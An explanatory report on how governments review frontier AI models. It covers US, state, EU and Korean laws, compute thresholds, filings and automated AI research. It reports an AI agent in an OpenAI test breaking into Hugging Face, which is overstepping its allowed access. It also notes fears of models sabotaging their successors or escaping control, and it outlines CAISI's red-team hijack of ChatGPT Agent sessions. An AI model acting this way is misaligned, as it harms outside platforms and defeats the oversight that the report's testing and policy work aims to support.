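# Government review and reporting of frontier AI models, and its extension to automated AI research

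## What governments review today, and what automated AI research is

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They write text and software, and with access to a computer they can work as agents, carrying out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. Since 2023 governments have asked, and in some places required, the companies that build these models to report on the risks of new ones, give official testers early access and disclose serious incidents. The definition of a frontier model varies by jurisdiction. European and Californian legislators based theirs mainly on how much computation goes into training, while the current US federal scheme uses how good a model is at hacking.

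Most of these duties apply when a company releases a model to people outside it. That timing made more sense when companies had little use for a model before selling it. Companies now use unreleased models for their own research, including research on how to build the next model.

### One model from training to use

An American company building a new frontier model starts by training it. For weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips adjust the billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well. Further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse some requests. Engineers measure the size of the run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. No American agency has to approve the run before it starts. The European Union gets involved earlier than most governments. Under its AI Act, a company that wants to offer the model in Europe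 has to notify the European Commission once the run crosses a set number of FLOP.

Employees start using a model as soon as it works well enough. A company's use of its own model for its own work is called internal deployment, whether or not the model is ever released. Engineers have the model write code and run experiments, and security staff may have it attack practice networks. Governments see very little of this stage, though California requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so a review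 that started at release would have come too late to prevent it.

Testing overlaps with internal use. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse or unauthorised action. The company runs most evaluations itself, but government testers may take part, mainly from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that its staff can see what the underlying model can do, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent institute. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some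 of them on unreleased models.

So government testers sometimes see a model that the public cannot use, but only by invitation. They learn little from testing it about how the company is using it before release. Their work is called pre-release review, which means a government's examination of a model before release, whether or not the government can stop the release.

Companies usually release a model in stages. A company may open the model to a few chosen customers first and to the public some weeks later, and both steps count as release. Most of the required paperwork is due at this stage. In California the company has to publish a report along with the model; in China it would have to file a public chatbot with the regulator before launch. American federal law has no such requirement, but the White House still delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in mid-2026 before approving it, as the AI policy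 newsletter Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Once customers have the model, they and any attackers discover what the testers missed. Most duties to report incidents start at this stage, and a government can still act against the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the example of the administration making Anthropic suspend access to a model that showed advanced cyber capabilities.

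### Reports, evaluations, audits and licences

A headline about the government "vetting" a model can refer to any of four quite different things.

A report is a company's own account of how it assessed the risks of its model, what it found and what it did about them. The company sends the report to an agency or publishes it on its website. Readers depend on the company's candour and on its choice of what to measure.

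An evaluation produces direct evidence about a model. For example, a tester gives the model software with a hidden flaw and records whether the model finds it. The result applies only to the version of the model and the set of tools tested, and a careless test can mislead. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, said in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

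An audit mostly examines the company. An independent outside body checks the developer's practices or claims against a stated standard, for instance whether it ran the tests that its safety policy promises and whether the logs match the published report. Where there is no outside standard, the auditor can check only whether the company kept its own promises. Audits have recently become prominent in American policy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that provides for internal and external auditors, and that the White House has since set 31 December as the deadline for hiring the external ones.

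A licence is permission that a company must get from an authority before it can lawfully release a model. None of the other three makes release conditional on approval by itself, though a law can attach consequences to each. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump expressly stated that he was not authorising any mandatory licensing of new models. Hashim and colleagues nonetheless say that a Senate licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, would in effect formalise what his administration already does. The delay of GPT-5.6 partly supports this view. But a licensing statute would normally include written criteria and a way to contest a refusal, whereas Transformer attributed the decision to block Anthropic's models to a struggle for influence among people with access to the president.

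The Associated Press pointed out that, for car safety, US government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. CAISI runs the equivalent of the crash tests on AI models, but it sets no binding standards and stopped publishing its results in 2026.

### The main bodies and instruments

In the table, "voluntary" means that a developer breaks no law by declining to take part.

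| Body or instrument | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Tests frontier models under agreements with their developers | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14409 (US, 2026) | Offers developers a federal check of models with advanced cyber capabilities before release | Voluntary |
| UK AISI | Tests frontier models and studies their risks for the British government | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Sets documentation duties for general-purpose models, and risk and incident duties for the largest | Binding |
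| California's SB 53 (2025) | Requires safety frameworks, public reports and incident reports | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Imposes similar duties | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's frontier AI law (2026) | Imposes similar duties | Binding |
| China's filing rules | Require a security assessment and a filing before a public generative AI service launches | Binding |

The three state laws all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of them requires a licence. China's rules come closest to licensing, since a provider has to satisfy them before the public can use its service.

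CAISI is weaker than its place at the top of the table might suggest. Neither companies nor other federal officials are legally obliged to heed its findings, Transformer noted in July. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but its funding is almost six times CAISI's according to Transformer, and about eight times according to the Associated Press, which put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year. CAISI's leadership has also been unsettled. One director lasted days in April 2026 and his successor a few months, and by November the head of the parent institute was standing in. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most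 of the literature still uses the old name.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out that because the scheme in the June order is voluntary, a major developer can decline to take part. It added that the government might define the covered models too narrowly, or that the time for review might be too short to find the risks. The last two problems could also arise in a mandatory scheme.

### From the 2023 order to the bills of December 2026

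- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, under which developers of the largest models have to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's first incarnation, follows from it.
- 29 August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI become the first companies to sign testing agreements with the institute, for access to major new models before and after release. The announcement is NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.
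- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day back in office. The testing agreements survive. His administration later renames the institute and renegotiates them, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* recounts.
- September and December 2025: the governors of California and New York sign their states' frontier AI laws.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
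- Spring 2026: the Illinois legislature passes its frontier model bill, a few weeks before the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the state laws with a federal draft. The bill has become law by October.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 19 November 2026: Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer publish the outline of a SAFE AI Act, which they present in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). On the same day Representative Lori Trahan summarises a stricter version of her FRONTIER Act, a bill from the summer.
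- 3 December 2026: Senator Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act comes out in the same week.

The US federal government moved from a reporting requirement to voluntary participation, while states wrote binding rules. The Congressional Research Service also sees an apparent shift in federal focus from AI safety under Biden, such as whether a model acts on human values, to security under Trump, such as protection from cyberattack.

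The bills of November and December would restore federal duties and go well beyond those of 2023, but as of 4 December none of them was law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take over in January, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final text, and that Trump had bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

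### Automated AI research

AI companies improve their models largely by running many, mostly routine experiments. In automated AI research, AI systems do this work, designing, building and testing other AI systems with varying amounts of human direction.

Suppose an engineer suspects that a model would learn faster if its training material came in a different order. She describes the idea to an agent in two sentences and leaves it to work. The agent reads the company's training code, writes a version that reorders the material and starts six small training runs, three with the old order and three with the new. One run crashes. The agent reads the error message, finds that the chip ran out of memory, changes a setting and restarts the run. When all six runs have finished, the agent compares how well the resulting models predict text they were not trained on. The models trained with the new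 order do slightly better, so the agent writes a page recommending a larger trial. The engineer reads it and decides whether the idea justifies using more chips.

All of this happens inside the company, with no new product to file and no finished model for an outsider to test, so there is nothing to review under most of the instruments in the table.

The engineer in this example still supplied the question and made the decision, but a company could hand both tasks to AI agents. One agent would propose the experiments and another would check the results. Successful changes would go into the next model without a person reading those results. If that model did the same job better, and its successor better still, the company would have recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same.

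Writers define automated AI research differently, which will matter to anyone drafting a rule. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reserve the term for AI systems that help build new models "with little human involvement". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) uses it for the use of powerful new models to develop more advanced successors, and doesn't mention how much people still do. Companies whose models write code for the next generation arguably meet the looser definition already. To determine whether they meet the stricter one, someone would have to measure how much of the work people still direct.

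People who want governments to review automated AI research fear that a model no outsider has examined could introduce flaws into its successor, or even sabotage it, long before a release prompts testing. They also fear that if each model speeds up development of the next, capabilities will grow faster than anyone can test or regulate them.

The demand now comes from inside the industry too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November that companies be required to assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or deploy it internally, as Common Dreams reported. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) also argues that Congress should act on automated AI research.

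Two of the bills already address automated AI research. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. The SAFE AI Act draft goes further. Government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment, and CAISI could require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight over their development. Hashim and colleagues judge that this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. However, most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

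## Deciding who must report and what the report contains

The federal reporting duties described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) are still proposals, so an American developer's routine reports go to state agencies and, if it offers its models in Europe or South Korea, to the authorities there. The developer first has to work out which of these laws apply to it, which usually means estimating how much computation went into its model.

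### The tests of coverage

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bases developers' duties on training compute and revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and nearly all the demanding duties apply to this group.

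New York's final law uses the same two numbers. The legislature's first version of the RAISE Act also had a cost test of more than $100 million spent on computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's. The consolidated law, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

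The Illinois General Assembly used the same thresholds in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Some of its duties start a year later.

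Most companies that work with AI fall outside all three laws. A bank that builds a customer service tool on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer, and neither is a cloud company that only hosts the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) makes this point about New York, and it also applies to the other two states because their definitions are nearly identical.

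The revenue test also excludes some companies at the frontier. A start-up could spend several billion dollars of investors' money on a training run while earning almost no revenue. It would still have to publish a basic report on its model, but not an assessment of the model's risks. It couldn't be fined for not publishing the basic report, because the civil penalties in all three statutes apply only to large frontier developers.

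The European Union's compute threshold is ten times lower, and it has no revenue test. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. Developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training material.

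South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems that exceed a computing threshold and also meet criteria for how advanced and how risky they are. The government sets the threshold by decree, currently at 10^26 FLOP.

### Estimating training compute

Nobody counts the operations in a training run one by one. Engineers use an approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

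Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that it learns from. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. The training procedure then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token.

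Take a model with 300 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is nine times the EU's line and 10% short of the American one.

The formula counts only active parameters, the ones used to process a given token, because many large models send each token through only part of the network. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active for any one token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU's threshold. Using the total by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25, far above it.

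A second estimate, based on the hardware, multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 50,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of it, perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second and would need about 52 days to train the model above. An official who doubts a developer's token count can use this method to check it against the company's chip rental records. The two estimates won't match exactly, since the first leaves out some of the work of handling long texts and the second may include runs that failed. If an estimate of 9 × 10^25 operations is just over 10% too low, the model is above the American threshold.

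The state laws do little to expose such an error. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish a new model's training compute. The developer decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and a company that wrongly decides it hasn't will file nothing. The EU requires developers to include training compute in their technical documentation, which the Commission can demand to see.

### Training after the first run

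Developers usually keep training a model after the first run. Suppose the company in the example continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. If this uses 20% of the original compute, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold.

All three state laws, in almost identical words, add the computing power used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run. California and New York also count computing power that the developer "intends to use", so a company that plans to use the full 1.08 × 10^26 is a frontier developer from the day it starts training.

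The EU's count is broader. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, covers all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including synthetic data generation. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 300 billion active parameters uses about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 5 trillion tokens of training text for another model, which is almost a third of the EU's threshold. The state definitions don't mention synthetic data. South Korea also uses a cumulative figure.

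Adding up the training compute is less helpful when a different company does the extra training. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a second company trains it further with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The total exceeds 10^26 FLOP. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, and neither company has used enough. On a plain reading, the finished model is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer. The Illinois definition is worded more loosely and might cover the second company.

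The Commission addressed this problem in guidelines of July 2025. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. An extra 20% would not be enough. The first company would still have its own duties because its model exceeded the EU's threshold from the start.

### What goes into the filings

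SB 53's central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a capability has become dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must publish the framework, review it every year and comply with it.

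A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to keep the framework vague. A company that promises to run a named biological weapons test on every model before release will be in breach the first time it skips the test, but one that promises "appropriate evaluations" will rarely be in breach. California asks developers to describe how they "approach" each topic. The text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. New York's officials could use this wording to reject a vague framework, but it is not yet clear whether they will.

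The transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A company can put this information in the system card, the technical document that developers already tend to publish with a new model. Illinois also wants the summaries in a machine-readable format.

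Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and keep the full version for five years. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

New York and Illinois, unlike California, also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement listing their business names, addresses, main owners and contact persons. These developers must pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing the statement. Both states will publish the names of developers that have filed, so the public will at least be able to see which companies consider themselves covered.

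In Europe, the regulator sees much more than the public does. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily, sets out one way to comply with the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models. A developer that signs gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and, for each model, a report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The report describes the evaluations and safeguards and includes any reports from outside evaluators. The developer publishes a summary only where this would help to assess or reduce the risks. A developer that hasn't signed must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

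| Law | Routine filings | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, report at each release, summaries of internal-use risk | Public; summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
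| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York, plus an audit report from 2028 | Public; the state's emergency management agency | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | Notification and documentation; framework and model report under the code | AI Office; public summary of training material | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, about $20,000, for ignoring a corrective order |

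New York and Illinois can add $1,000 for each day that a developer operates without a disclosure statement. The amounts are small for companies of this size. A developer with $2 billion of revenue risks a fine of $1 million (0.05% of revenue) for a first violation in any of the three states, and up to $60 million (3%) in Europe. South Korea's government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

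### One release under all the laws

Larkspur is a fictional Californian company that had $2 billion of revenue in 2026. It has signed the EU's code and already offers an older frontier model throughout the United States. It is now training the model from the example, including the extra 20%, and will release it in the United States, Europe and South Korea on Tuesday 1 June 2027.

| Date | What Larkspur does | Recipient |
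|---|---|---|
| By 1 January 2027 | Files disclosure statements; makes sure that its published Californian framework also satisfies New York | New York and Illinois agencies |
| 4 January | Assigns chips to the new run and so knows that it will pass 10^25 FLOP | No one yet |
| By 18 January | Notifies the Commission, within two weeks of knowing | European Commission |
| By 15 February | Completes its framework under the EU code, within four weeks of notifying, and then sends it in | AI Office |
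| Every three months | Summarises any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Agencies in all three states |
| Before 1 June | Appoints a representative in the EU | AI Office can contact the representative |
| By 1 June | Publishes its transparency report and the EU summary of training material | Public |
| By 1 June | Submits its model report under the EU code | AI Office |
| By 1 December | Updates the model report, if the model is still among its most capable | AI Office |
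| By 1 January 2028 | Renews its Illinois disclosure statement; has a framework that satisfies Illinois | Illinois agency; public |
| By 1 January 2029 | Renews its New York disclosure statement | New York office |

The table leaves out South Korea because the timing there depends on the ministry's detailed rules. It also leaves out incident reports, whose deadlines are counted from the incident, and Larkspur's first Illinois audit, which falls in 2028.

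The European notification comes more than four months before the release. On the hardware assumed above, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP on its sixth day, but the two-week notification period starts as soon as Larkspur knows that the run will pass that threshold. Recital 112 of the AI Act explains that companies plan their computing budgets well in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will reach it.

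The Illinois bill delays the duty to publish a framework until 2028, but not the duty to publish transparency reports, which must summarise risk assessments made under that framework. Larkspur can refer to its Californian framework in the meantime. A developer without one would have to decide whether to omit the summaries during 2027, and a cautious lawyer would advise including them.

If Larkspur improves the model in September, it may have to publish a second transparency report. The report is required only if the model is "substantially modified", and Larkspur's own framework sets out how the company decides whether a change is substantial. A company that updates its models every few weeks has a reason to set a high threshold.

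### The first year of SB 53

Under SB 53, every large frontier developer should by now have a public framework, and every frontier model released since January 2026 should have a report. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and sorts capabilities into tiers. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. California can fine a company for breaking its framework, but probably not for breaking a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy.

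The most substantial review of the law, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026), comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. The report takes the phrase in its title from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor had commissioned.

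A year after the law passed, Ziosi and colleagues list basic design choices that California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. If nobody has settled how detailed a framework should be, each company has been free to choose its own level, and differences between two frameworks may reflect how the companies' lawyers wrote them more than how the models differ. They also say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

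These criticisms come from people who broadly support the law. After finishing their work on the report, three contributors joined organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball of the advisory group is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen works for the California emergency office that receives the filings.

Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, noted that the emergency office had not yet released its official reporting system, so developers had to report using the contact details on its website.

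Outsiders can see whether a framework exists, whether it covers the ten topics and whether a new model came with a report, but not the assessments behind the published summaries or the passages a company has redacted. The summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. An independent auditor could review some of this material on the public's behalf, but neither California nor New York requires one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

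From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must produce one on the reports received from employees. Both will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may show how often something went wrong but not at which company.

### Requests from the European Commission

The Commission has stronger tools than California for checking a company's claims. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can order the company to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the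 model.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but these powers have applied only since 2 August 2026, so the AI Office had to rely on cooperation for the first year. It can still begin informally, since Article 91 allows a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending a request.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the Commission has used the new powers. Article 91 does not require it to announce a request, and a company that receives one has little reason to publicise it. Four months without a public dispute could mean that the Commission has asked for nothing, or that companies have answered quietly. The Commission must, however, publish a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk, so outsiders can see whether a well-known model is missing.

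### Where the tests fail

Lawmakers chose training compute because more of it has generally produced more capable models, but the relationship is imprecise and weakens as methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance within a year, a competitor could match Larkspur's model in 2028 with 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That model would therefore be about as dangerous, but its developer would not have to report anything to California. The state's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may one day build models that pose catastrophic risks, and that further legislation may be needed.

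A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the training computation. The state laws count the computation used to train the small model but don't mention the computation used to train the large one. None of the laws counts the computation a model uses once it is running. A model that reasons about a problem for an hour may outperform a larger one that answers at once, but that hour doesn't add to its training total.

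When a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, others can retrain the model and may remove its safeguards in the process. This retraining can use less than a thousandth of the original compute. Neither the one-third rule in Europe nor the American definitions would normally cover the person who does it, although the change could matter more for safety than months of ordinary training.

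The law is hard to enforce against foreign developers even when it clearly applies to them. The AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and requires foreign developers to appoint a representative there. South Korea has a similar rule for larger foreign companies. A New York official who learns that a Chinese model is running on servers in the state could argue that the RAISE Act applies. But the cloud company that hosts the model isn't a frontier developer, and the developer may have no office, staff or money in the United States. The official would also have to rely on the developer's own account of how much compute it used.

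The fixed threshold can also cover too many companies. Chips get cheaper, and in a few years companies well behind the frontier may be training models with more than 10^26 FLOP. The revenue test will spare the small ones most of the paperwork, but large companies with unremarkable models will have to file in full.

### Compute tests and capability tests

An alternative is to measure what a model can do, as the US federal scheme does with its classified threshold for cyber capability. A capability test measures danger more directly than a FLOP count does. It would cover a dangerous model even if the model was small and efficient or had been modified with little compute, and it would exempt a large model with no dangerous capabilities.

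Governor Gavin Newsom seemed to lean this way when he vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), he called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The bill he signed a year later still used a compute threshold.

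SB 53 suggests why in its criteria for the definitions, which California's Department of Technology must review every year. Developers should be able to tell before they start training or deploying a model whether the law will apply to them. The test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result.

Compute does well on the first two points. Larkspur knows its planned total before training starts, and the calculation is simple. Verification is harder but feasible, since chips, electricity and cloud rentals all leave records. Capability tests do worse on all three. No one can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a rule meant to apply during training would take effect too late. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries and which tools the model gets. A developer that hopes to stay below the threshold has an incentive to test half-heartedly. If the threshold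 is classified, the developer also can't check the official result against a published standard.

For these reasons, compute works better for deciding who has to take part, and capability for deciding what they have to do. The EU's arrangement comes closest to this. A developer is covered once its model crosses 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can add a smaller model that proves unusually capable, and the developer's further duties depend on the risks it finds. The states use only a compute threshold to decide who is covered, and only developers that pass it have to write a framework defining dangerous capabilities.

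California's threshold is also harder to change than the European one. The Commission can change the European threshold by delegated act, which is faster than passing new legislation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general revise the definitions by regulation, but the final version leaves that to the legislature. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

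## Getting access to a model and testing it before release

A company's filings describe tests that the company chose and ran itself. A government needs access to the model to check those tests. The European Commission can require access, but CAISI and UK AISI get it only if the developer agrees.

### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described these as all the major American frontier labs, but the five don't include Meta, which also builds large models. No statute establishes CAISI. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.

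An evaluation starts when the developer gives CAISI an unreleased model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a tester asks a model with normal safeguards to break into a practice network and it refuses, the tester learns that the refusal training worked once, but not whether the model could have broken in. Someone who steals the model or gets around the refusals can use that underlying ability. A thorough test therefore needs the version without safeguards to show the most help a criminal could get, and the normal version to show how hard that help would be to get.

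Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. CAISI is a small computing centre and has few people who can judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent would help someone make one. Some of the knowledge needed is secret, so the agreements also allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST. After testing, CAISI gives the developer its findings, and the developer decides what to change. CAISI can test the model again after release.

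OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such collaboration. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and tried to attack it after its release in July 2025. The team found two previously unknown security flaws. At first the testers thought the product's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. After more work, they combined the flaws with another technique and took over the agent's session in about half of their attempts. CAISI would probably have missed this attack if testing had stopped at release.

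### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump's June 2026 order created a second route, which runs through the security agencies and covers only cyber capability. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set it up. NIST has only a consulting role.

The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, for models' cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Readers disagree about what the director determines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as whether a model is covered. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)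 interprets it as when to share test results with developers and researchers. The order's wording fits the first reading better, since the previous sentence uses "determine" for the coverage threshold, not for sharing results.

 

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

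The 30 days of government access end sooner than many news reports suggested. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described them as coming before public release, but under the Federal Register text, developers give access "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 22 October, the government's access would start on 1 September at the earliest, and the period would end on 1 October. The order has no rule on access during the three weeks between the two releases. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offers four days is still within the framework.

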